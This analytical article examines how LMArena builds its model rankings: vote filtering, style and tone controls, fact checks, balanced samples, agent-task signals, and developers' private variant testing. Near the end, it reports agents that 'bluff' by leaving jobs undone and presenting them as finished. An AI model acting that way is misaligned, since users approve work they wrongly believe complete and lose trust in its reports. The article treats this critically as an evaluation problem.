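LMArena discards some votes before it fits the scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers changes since July 2025, the company limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes around 10% of votes. It also removes battles in which the user tried to identify a model, for example by asking its name. These make up less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 it began to exclude users whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal, because it judged that their choices were arbitrary and had little to do with the answers.

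The company then adjusts for how often each model appears, because it shows some models far more than others and a recent release has had less time to collect votes. If every result fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, this imbalance would hardly matter, because any mix of opponents would lead to about the same scores. Since real results contain inconsistencies like the one between A, B and C, a model could benefit from facing an opponent it does unusually well against. LMArena therefore gives less weight to common kinds of battle and more to rare ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy page, says that this keeps the scores unbiased however the company chooses the matchups. That is a fair claim about the choice of opponents, but reweighting does not correct for who visits the site. LMArena acknowledges in its changelog that the adjustment also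 widens the intervals and so produces more ties.

Conversations with a single chosen model generally do not affect the ranking, but since May 2026 LMArena has turned 10% of them into battles between two randomly drawn models and counted the votes. These votes showed that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. LMArena added a term for each bias to the fit, so that the calculation attributes the advantage to the position or the company instead of adding it to the model's score. Style control, its adjustment for length and formatting, works in a similar way.

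A public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually has more, before LMArena lists it. If LMArena collected the votes before the model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Some scores now appear sooner through AutoEval, a system described in the July 2026 post. AutoEval uses a program that LMArena trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. It has the new model answer prompts from real battles, compares the answers with those of rival models, and feeds the predicted votes into the usual ranking calculation. Producing a score takes less than an hour, and LMArena labels it as automatic until people have voted.

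To test AutoEval, the company trained it on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released after that. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In direct comparisons, AutoEval picked the better model every time when the gap was above 15 points and more than 90% of the time when it was above 10. It is a good guide to roughly where a new model ranks. But it would be much less reliable at deciding which model was first in late November, when the gaps between adjacent models at the top were all 8 points or less.

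The code for the ranking is public. By December 2025 LMArena had released Arena-Rank, a free Python package that it says it uses for all its leaderboards. The package replaced code from the LMSYS period that nobody had maintained since the project became a company. It fits the Bradley–Terry model, applies the reweighting and calculates the intervals. LMArena used to estimate the intervals by repeatedly resampling the votes at random and refitting the scores. The new code gets nearly the same intervals from a single equation, which is one reason it runs more than 30 times faster. The package can also rank competitors in other contests, and its examples include professional basketball and the video game Super Smash Bros.

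With a few lines of code, an outsider can download about 140,000 battles that LMArena released in July 2025 and produce a ranking from them. They can then check the arithmetic, try another treatment of ties, or see what happens without the reweighting. But LMArena releases only a fraction of its votes, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the current week's list or check which votes it threw out. Its conclusion that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data is therefore true only of the method.

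### How two votes changed the leader

Huang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and IBM used LMArena's public data to find out how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a ranking. They could not test every combination, because their set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena contains more than 1.6 billion possible pairs, and the number of larger groups is far higher.

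Their method first fits the scores to all the votes and picks two models with close scores, one just inside the top group and one just outside. It then estimates how much removing each vote would change the gap between them, including votes on battles that involved neither model. The researchers remove the votes with the largest effect and fit the scores again to see whether the order changes. This confirms any reversal they report, but the estimates may miss others. On about 50,000 votes, the check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

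For Chatbot Arena, the researchers had to delete two votes, about 0.003% of the total, to make the top two models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, swap places. In the deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved from second to first. The researchers asked a language model to review the two votes, and it judged that both differed from what a typical user would prefer.

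They ran the same test on other platforms, on battles judged by a language model, and on two sports. The table shows how many results they had to remove to change who was first.

| Contest | Judge | Results removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
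| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Deleting two votes can change the leader on Chatbot Arena only if the top models are nearly tied. An upset affects the scores more than an expected result does because it contradicts them more strongly, but it is still one vote among thousands. If a model has fought 5,000 battles, deleting one loss that it had only a 10% chance of suffering would raise its score by roughly 0.15 points. Two such deletions could therefore overturn only a lead of a fraction of a point, and with a lead that small, the order was already close to a coin toss.

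A fragile first place may simply mean that two competitors are about equally good. Basketball supports this reading. Careless voters don't decide NBA games, but removing 17 of almost 110,000 games was still enough to change the top team.

MT-bench, the most stable of the language-model contests, had experts judge answers to 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and careful prompts probably explain its stability. Both may well help, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a leader with a clear advantage is hard to displace however people vote. The version judged by a language model was also far more stable than any open arena, so human expertise can't be the whole explanation. Separating these causes would require experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same closely matched models on the same prompts.

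The researchers also deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed the same in 77 of the trials. On every other platform, it stayed the same in all 100. The two-vote result depends on choosing exactly the right votes with the full results in view, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a few ordinary visitors had not voted. Even so, the lead on Chatbot Arena is not secure, since the leader changed in almost a quarter of the random trials.

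Ranking models by their confidence intervals, so that several can share first place, makes the top of the ranking somewhat harder to change. Huang and colleagues still changed the group in first place by removing 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total.

The swaps the study describes on Chatbot Arena were between neighbouring models, so they don't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary. Deleting three votes, for instance, swapped fifth and sixth place. The study did not show that a handful of votes could lift a model from the middle of the list to the top, and the arithmetic makes that very unlikely. To close Kimi K3.1 Pro's 41-point gap with Carbon in mid-November, someone would have had to delete hundreds of Kimi's losses, out of fewer than 4,000 battles in all.

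In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the runner-up by close to 40 points. That lead was much too large to come from a few odd votes, but it still meant voters would prefer the runner-up in about 44 of every 100 battles.

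## What do voters reward, and can the scores be corrected for it?

LMArena's voters tend to favour longer and warmer answers, and a model's popularity with them is a poor guide to whether its factual claims are true. Statistical corrections can reduce the influence of length and formatting, but they cannot make up for voters not having judged accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead in March 2025 was too large to be luck, but it does not show whether voters preferred what the model said or how it said it.

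### Surge AI's examples of wrong answers that won

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In another, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's 64 or so.

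Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, blames voters for skimming. It says a model can easily gain votes by writing much longer responses, adding bold headings and bullet points, and using emojis.

The two examples show that voters sometimes reward a clear mistake. The 52% figure is harder to interpret. If reviewers choose a winner in every battle, they will disagree with about half the votes even when voters choose at random, and in a sample of 500, 52% is too close to half to distinguish from random voting. LMArena's votes as a whole can't be that uninformative about quality as Surge AI judges it, because they separate much stronger models from much weaker ones. Some of the disagreements may have come from closely matched answers, or from prompts on which reasonable people differ.

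Surge AI also says LMArena has no quality control. The site does filter abnormal voting patterns, but that would not catch a sincere voter who believes a confidently stated mistake.

Research outside LMArena supports part of the complaint. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of how people and language models judge machine-written text, found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which is the opposite of what an evaluator who cares most about accuracy would want.

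### Why style might deserve to count

In a July 2026 post on accuracy, Arena defended its voters' interest in presentation: "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." A recipe in numbered steps is easier to cook from than the same recipe in a single paragraph. A reply about a parking fine may be longer because it mentions the appeal deadline. Someone who wants a joke or a pep talk is mostly asking for style.

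Voters wrote the prompt, so they also know things that an outside reviewer doesn't, such as whether they wanted a quick answer or a full explanation. A reviewer who disagrees with them about a birthday poem is no better informed than they are and just has different taste.

This defence works best when voters want to use the answer. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke distinguishes between judging answers and getting work done with them. Someone who asks a question only to compare models may be won over by a long, friendly reply, but a programmer with a broken system will soon notice if that reply didn't fix it. Goedecke uses this to explain why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models struggled on LMArena even though many people considered them the best available for most of 2024.

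Goedecke also doubts that voters can recognise the better of two strong models even when they try. Two models gave Goedecke long, detailed accounts of Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India that broadly agreed but emphasised different motives. Choosing between them on substance would have required a historian. Most voters in that position can judge only the presentation, so a tie would be more honest.

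### How style control works

LMArena's researchers had acknowledged the problem by August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. Its answer was style control, which works as follows:

1. For every battle, the software counts four things in each answer: tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold passages and lists.
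2. It turns each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.
3. It rescales the differences so that researchers can compare the effect of length with the effect of, say, headings.
4. It adds them to the Bradley–Terry regression as extra variables, alongside the identities of the two models.
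5. It estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together from the votes.
6. It ranks the models by strength alone, which amounts to predicting who would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

In symbols, the fit becomes

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × headings difference + …

where each γ is the estimated effect of one style feature. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on a different scale.

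Suppose models A and B meet 200 times. A writes the longer answer in 150 battles and wins 90 of them, or 60%. It writes the shorter answer in the other 50 and wins 20, or 40%. Overall A wins 55% of the time, which would normally put it 35 points ahead. But the longer answer wins 60% of the time whichever model wrote it, so style control would attribute A's whole lead to writing the longer answer more often and rate the two models as equally strong.

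The same numbers could also arise if A wrote at length when it had more to contribute, and voters rewarded the extra content. Style control would still remove the 35 points, even though they reflected real quality. LMSYS acknowledges this weakness. Showing step-by-step reasoning, to use its example, can make an answer both longer and better. The regression shows only that length and winning are correlated. To separate the causes, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, for instance by showing voters longer and shorter versions of answers.

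### How much length and formatting matter

LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting. In a regression with all four features, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of the time. An answer with the same advantage in lists would win less than 51% of the time.

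Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the regression, with the coefficient for lists rising to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that ignores length attributes some of length's effect to lists.

A 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 43 points, slightly more than the gap between first and 24th place in mid-November 2026. The comparison is rough because the effect dates from 2024 and a model's answers would have to be consistently that much longer than its rivals' to gain all 43 points. Still, an effect that would barely show between a strong model and a weak one can change the order of models with close scores.

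The table shows how style control changed the ranks of six models in August 2024, on all prompts and on a set of harder ones. Several models have the same starting rank because LMArena still allowed ties.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
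| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The leader kept its place, so style alone didn't explain its position. The two small models fell a long way, which fits the suspicion that they had been winning on presentation but doesn't prove it. The correction would also have lowered them if their longer answers were more useful.

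Liu (2026), working outside the company, measured the influence of style in about 98,000 of LMArena's published battles. Liu's program used 11 features of the answers, including word count, bold text and hedging, but not their meaning. Given a random win and a random loss, it rated the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was again the best predictor. Bullet points slightly reduced a model's chances of winning, and a measure of flattery made no detectable difference.

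By one common statistical measure, these features accounted for only about 4% of the variation in results. Liu infers that quality clearly matters. It surely does, but the other 96% also includes differences in taste, careless votes and luck.

Liu then examined battles between models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. In these battles, the style program scored 58.5%, while predictions based on the models' win rates scored 53%. Word count lost about three-quarters of its influence, and paragraphs and bullet points became more important. Liu concludes that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant".

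The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The prediction from win rates was bound to do badly, because Liu had selected models with nearly equal win rates. Even equally strong models don't give equally good answers to every prompt. The better organised answer may also reflect a better understanding of the question, so the program could be detecting quality through its visible signs. And 58.5% is not much better than guessing.

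### Tone and emojis

Style control can adjust only for features that LMArena measures. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the chatbot's tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive.

In the raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. The version of the post on Arena's current site suggests that very negative answers did well because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer one that does it properly.

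These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because a cheerful answer may also be longer or come from a stronger model. In the full regression, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and 0.238 for length, which was close to its value the year before. Even these adjusted effects may partly reflect differences in quality. LMArena's sample of a negative answer criticises the wording of a riddle about Sally's brothers and sisters, then says that Sally has seven sisters, when the correct answer is one. A voter could have rejected that reply for its error rather than its tone.

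Emojis had almost no effect of their own. Their coefficient was −0.004, and it stayed near zero when the researchers removed length and formatting from the regression. This counts against Surge AI's advice to use them, and seems to conflict with *From Lists to Emojis*, a paper on format bias that includes emojis among the patterns that win favour. Emojis might still help by making an answer seem more cheerful, but that effect would show up in the regression's coefficient for tone.

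The new adjustment lowered Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4, and raised Claude 3.7, whose style was plainer. It has the same weakness as the original, since LMArena acknowledges that a positive tone and a good answer may go together for reasons it hasn't measured. Style effects also vary with the task. According to Arena's changelog, LMArena restored the ordinary Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

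### Faster answers can win votes too

Voters might also prefer a model for its speed, which can't be seen in the text of its answers. Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced 127 tokens a second in November 2026, nearly three times Gemini 4 Carbon's 46. In *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores*, O'Shei (2026) describes an analysis by the blogger micjm, which found that speed influenced votes on the Agent Duel leaderboard nearly as much as capability did, mainly because people often voted before the answers had finished. Taking Neon's speed into account, micjm projected a score of 1,066 for it, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 1,078.

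Agent Duel is a different platform from LMArena, so the effect may not be the same size on LMArena. On LMArena's text list for late November, Carbon was 15 points ahead of Neon despite being slower. Speed therefore didn't decide which of the two ranked higher, although Neon might have been further behind if it had been slower.

Other leaderboard operators have treated speed as a factor in votes. Cognition, which runs a voting contest inside its coding tool, subtitled its first results, *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, "The People Want Speed". The data company Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a correction for loading time as well as length and formatting. LMArena's published style and sentiment adjustments do not correct for loading time.

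Whether to remove the effect of speed depends on what the score is for. A fast reply benefits someone chatting, and O'Shei points out that it also saves time when an agent carries out many steps in a row. But a person who votes before the slower model has finished hasn't compared the two full answers, and adjusting the scores later can't recover the choice they would have made.

### Checking the facts separately

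LMArena's July 2026 post responds more directly to the fear that good presentation hides mistakes. The company checks the claims in answers instead of adjusting for style. Its software samples battles, splits each answer into individual claims and discards any that a web search couldn't settle, such as opinions and details of invented stories. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on accuracy, by a larger margin if the gap is wide.

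A combined Bradley–Terry fit gives these factual results 25% of the weight by default and people's votes the other 75%. If one answer makes claims and the other makes none, the first ties on facts if its claims are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false. A model could therefore score well on facts by avoiding factual claims, and LMArena relies on people's votes to penalize this.

The company had checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary text battles, answers averaged five checkable claims and 87% of all claims were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models that won more votes were only slightly more factual, and the company describes the two qualities as "largely orthogonal", or nearly unrelated. Most of the top models by preference lost points as the weight on facts increased. Anthropic's and Google's models fell or stayed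 level, while OpenAI's models and Grok rose or stayed level.

This is better evidence for Surge AI's concern than its own 500 votes, and it comes from the company Surge AI was attacking. It supports a more modest conclusion, though. Voters as a group do not seem to prefer falsehoods, but they reward accuracy much less than a reader might assume from a model's rank. The comparison is also between whole models, so it doesn't show how often voters choose a false answer over a true one.

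Both of Surge AI's examples involve the kind of claim that the new system should be able to check. But LMArena introduced the factual ranking as an option that readers have to switch on. The default list still ranked models without it, so companies could keep advertising high ranks that didn't reflect the fact checks.

### Harder prompts

Another approach is to count only votes on demanding questions. In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, which uses a filter to select prompts that are specific and require deep reasoning. Only 5.5% of prompts pass, compared with about a third for the older Hard category. The company also sorted prompts into eight occupational groups, including medicine, law and mathematics, each with its own leaderboard.

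When strong models all answer an easy question well, voters have little left to compare except style. Harder questions give weaker models more chances to fail visibly. LMArena reports that the expert prompts separate models more sharply. A month after the launch, its *Studying the Frontier* used them to compare 42 models that reason before answering with 97 that don't.

The company describes the prompts as coming from expert users, but it filters them by their content, not by the users' qualifications. A detailed question about a drug interaction may come from a pharmacist who can spot an error or a worried patient who can't. Harder questions can make the problem worse, because their answers are harder to check. Goedecke's question about Cornwallis was difficult to judge because both models answered it well.

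Using only hard prompts may not remove the influence of style. In the 2024 results, style control still moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th on the Hard list. LMArena also applied style control to the expert prompts in its December analysis, so it evidently didn't think filtering the prompts was enough.

The stricter filter also leaves fewer votes. A model with 20,000 votes overall would have about 1,100 on expert prompts if those prompts made up their usual share of its votes, and its margin of error would be roughly four times as wide. Sharper differences between models partly offset this, but small gaps between the top models would be even harder to measure.

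### A balanced sample of voters

Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, replaced self-selected voters with a balanced sample in a project called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 people in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models. All three researchers work at Prolific, which has an interest in showing the value of paid, carefully chosen samples.

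The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically spent about 15 minutes on a comparison. They chose their own topic, and the site sent each message to two unnamed models at once. They had to send at least three messages before judging, and the median conversation had six turns. A language model checked for one-word or copied messages, and participants who received three warnings had to leave, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

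Participants judged each pair on four qualities and then picked an overall winner, with a tie available every time. The researchers analysed the results with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that treats a tie as a third outcome:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

Here Z is the sum of the three numerators, and a larger ν makes ties more common. A's advantage, η, combines the general difference in strength between the models with adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then weighted the groups by their share of the population in census data, so if people over 55, for instance, are underrepresented in the sample, their preferences count for more.

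Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The paid, balanced sample agreed with LMArena's volunteers about the leader, so the model's success on LMArena was probably not just due to who visits the site.

The groups did disagree about other models. A model's rank in a given age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preference could move one several places. But that applies to every kind of group, and the average difference was about twice as large for age groups as for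 the others.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found substantial disagreement between groups of LMArena voters, including cases in which two groups preferred opposite models from the same pair. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many people from each group voted.

A fairer sample does not make people better at spotting errors. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or an ordinary chat may not give people enough information to judge safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th at the time on HELM, a collection of standard technical tests. The researchers treat the contrast between that rank and the model's popularity with participants as evidence that technical tests fail to measure what people value. But it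 also means balanced sampling does not close the gap between popularity and test performance.

The separate questions help by showing why a model does well. Grok-3 came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style, a difference that a single vote would have hidden. But separate questions may not improve the judgements themselves. *Style Over Substance* also proposed rating several qualities separately. This made language models better judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the public's ratings.

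### Signals from completed work

LMArena's newest correction does not use head-to-head votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer jobs, such as building a website or analysing a set of files. The user works with one unnamed model, which can search the web, write files and run commands on a computer. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks, of which the largest category was writing code, at 17.5%.

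The site assigns each session a model at random. This is a real experiment of the kind that style control lacks, because chance ensures that no model gets easier jobs or more patient users on average. For each signal, LMArena estimates

effect of model M = average result in sessions with M − average result across all models

and combines the effects into a score called net improvement. A positive score means that the model does better than the average one.

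At launch there were five signals: whether users clicked to approve the finished task, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, whether it responded well to corrections, how quickly it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist. By November the main index had dropped the last signal and weighted the other four equally.

The signal for corrections, called steerability, originally counted only what happened after a user corrected the model, so it could score a model higher even if it made more mistakes. Suppose one agent makes 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes one when told, while another makes 40 and fixes 36. The first would score 50% and the second 90%, although the second needed 20 times as many corrections and left more mistakes unfixed. This flaw lowered the scores of the best new models most, because they needed correcting less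 often. On 30 September 2026 LMArena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge, so a model now gets credit for being right first time. Repeated corrections now weigh more heavily than a single one that the model deals with at once.

Two weeks later the company fixed a similar fault in the signal for failed commands, which had not rewarded a model for making no failed commands. To its credit, the company published its reasons for both changes. But readers could still have trouble finding out what the scores mean, because the help page Arena updated on 18 November continued to describe steerability as the share of corrections that lead to a satisfactory fix.

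Random assignment has limits here too. The site may switch models mid-session if a response seems likely to fail, which could hide a weak model's mistakes unless the analysis accounts for the switch. Users also decide whether to click the approval button. If people who dislike a result tend to leave without clicking, a model that drives them away may look better than it should.

Three of the four signals still depend on what users think of the work. Their opinion is better evidence than a vote after a quick read, because they have a job to finish and may already have run the code or opened the file. But it is unreliable when a fault is hard to see. Arena's launch post describes agents that left part of a job undone and presented it as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may approve the task and thank the agent. Since October 2026, a separate Alignment Index has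 measured how often agents claim to have completed work that they haven't, but it does not count towards the main agent ranking.

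## Can a developer climb the ranking without building a better model?

A developer can gain points on LMArena through luck alone, by testing many versions of a model in private and releasing the one that scores highest. With the number of votes LMArena usually collects, this adds perhaps 10 to 20 points. Choosing or training a version to suit the voters can add more, and LMArena and its critics disagree about whether such a version is a better model. Meta went further in April 2025 by advertising the score of a version of Llama 4 that it had not released.

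### What the Cohere-led study counted

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed study of these practices. Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. They studied the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, though some battles go back to 2023. Most of the data came from LMArena's public releases. The researchers added 43,729 battles that LMArena had shared with Cohere because Cohere's models took part, and 197,217 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's servers.

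Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the other five worked at universities. The paper discloses that the study began in November 2024, when the Cohere researchers asked LMArena why one of their models, Aya Expanse, appeared in so few battles. During those talks they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model at the same time. Cohere had a commercial reason to object to this private testing, but it also had records that someone without a model on the site could not have obtained.

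LMArena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them with software that visited the site regularly between January and March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles. The software asked the models who they were, which disqualifies a vote under LMArena's rules, then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and declared a tie.

The researchers used the answers to trace 64 private models to ten organisations. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Sixteen more Meta models appeared only on the image leaderboard, bringing Meta's total to 43. The answers from another 14 models did not identify their developers.

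Language models' answers about who made them are unreliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT. Most of the Meta attributions are more reliable because the models gave the same answer many times. "Kronus" identified itself as a Meta model 73 times, although "unicorn-engine-4" did so only once. LMArena's published response does not dispute the count.

The 27 models may not all have been attempts at the same place on the leaderboard, because Meta was preparing more than one Llama 4 model. The researchers could not see the private scores or learn how Meta used them, so they could tell that Meta tested on a large scale, but not how many points it gained.

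### Whether the testing was secret, and who could do it

Singh and colleagues call the practice an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024.

Both descriptions are partly right. The policy LMSYS published (2024) explained that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test was complete. It did not mention that one developer could test many variants at once. A small laboratory that read the policy would have known about private testing, but might not have thought of entering ten versions of the same model.

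LMArena says any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found six Cohere variants. They say Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and that they needed the variants for their experiments.

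Company size does not fully explain the researchers' own count of private models, which includes only three from OpenAI and one from xAI, but also one each from the much smaller Reka and StepFun. They found none from university laboratories and infer that only some developers knew private testing was possible. Universities might also have had fewer unreleased models to test, so their absence is weak evidence of favouritism.

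LMArena also defended itself to critics on X by saying that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases, so nobody can simply report the best result from testing. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), Willison objected that a developer can compare all the private scores and release the variant with the highest one. The published score then belongs to the released model but is still the best of many.

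### How luck raises the best score

Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model under ten codenames. Each has a true Arena score of 1,400, measured with a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the measured scores will fall within 10 points of 1,400. The highest of the ten will be about 1,415 on average. If the developer releases that copy, its score will be about 15 points too high, although the model is no better than the other nine. In the last week of November 2026, 15 points separated first place from third.

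Extra copies help less and less. The best of two identical copies scores about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of fifty about 22. Votes reduce the problem because they make each score more precise. For evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues give the formula

standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

A standard error of 10 points therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes, and 3,000 votes bring it down to 6.3.

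The researchers originally reported a much larger gain, about 100 points, from testing ten variants. Their simulation gave the variants different true scores, centred on 1,200. Chance in the votes could not have produced so large a gain. For the best of ten to finish 100 points above the average, the true scores need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Two variants drawn at random would then typically be about 73 points apart, enough for the stronger one to win 60% of their battles. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of variants that may be identical or only marginally different.

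In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen, and that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real battles. According to its response, the best of 50 variants gained only about 11 points when each had 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues then revised the paper. In their new simulation, which generates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, 20 variants produce a gain of about 50 points, although a summary box in the revised paper still gives the old figure of 100 points from ten variants. They also calculated the gain from luck alone, using identical variants, and got 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Their approximation runs a little high, and an exact calculation with the same assumptions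 gives about 14. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on the effect of luck.

LMArena adds, correctly, that the error disappears as new votes arrive after release, because those votes were not part of the selection, but this takes time. If a score is 15 points too high on 1,200 votes and LMArena pools old and new votes, another 1,200 would halve the error. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take 10,800 new votes. Votes can also stop arriving, as they did for Gemini 4 Carbon while it was still in first place. There is no evidence that Google picked Carbon from a batch of variants, but a model chosen that way could keep part of the error in its score for as long as it remained on the list.

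### Choosing the version voters like

Most of the gain in the revised simulation comes from real differences between versions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example Singh and colleagues use, and LMArena collects 3,000 votes on each. The highest measured score will be about 39 points above the group's average. If LMArena repeated the test with new voters, the version with that score would keep about 36 of those points and lose about 4.

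LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which benefits users, so it does not consider the 36 points a distortion. According to The Decoder, the company wrote that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Developers always have to choose among candidates at the end of a project, and asking the public is a reasonable way to do it. If people receive the chosen version, its score accurately reflects the product.

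One objection to this practice is that it is unfair. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues compared two families of models, one slightly weaker on average than the other. The weaker family ranked higher because its developer could test several versions and pick the best, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one. The ranking would correctly show which of the two released models voters prefer, but it would mislead readers about which company generally builds stronger models.

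Singh and colleagues also point out that variants at the end of development often do well on different tasks, so picking the one with the highest Arena score may mean giving up some ability elsewhere. If one variant writes more appealing answers and another makes fewer mistakes in code, voters may favour the first for its style. When LMArena claims that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", it assumes that what its voters prefer is an improvement. Neither side has measured what developers give up when they choose a variant this way.

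The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, became suspicious of LMArena's ranking when a Gemini model was far ahead in first place but had done worse in his own use than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. He suggested also looking at rankings from OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch between developers' models, because its customers choose models for real work and have a reason to choose well. Willison liked the idea but noted that a single large customer could change that ranking by switching models. OpenRouter's customers also consider price, so a popular model there may be good value rather than the most capable.

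### Two copies of the same model, 17 points apart

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers used only two copies to avoid wasting volunteers' time.

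LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. It also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals, which the revised paper includes. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

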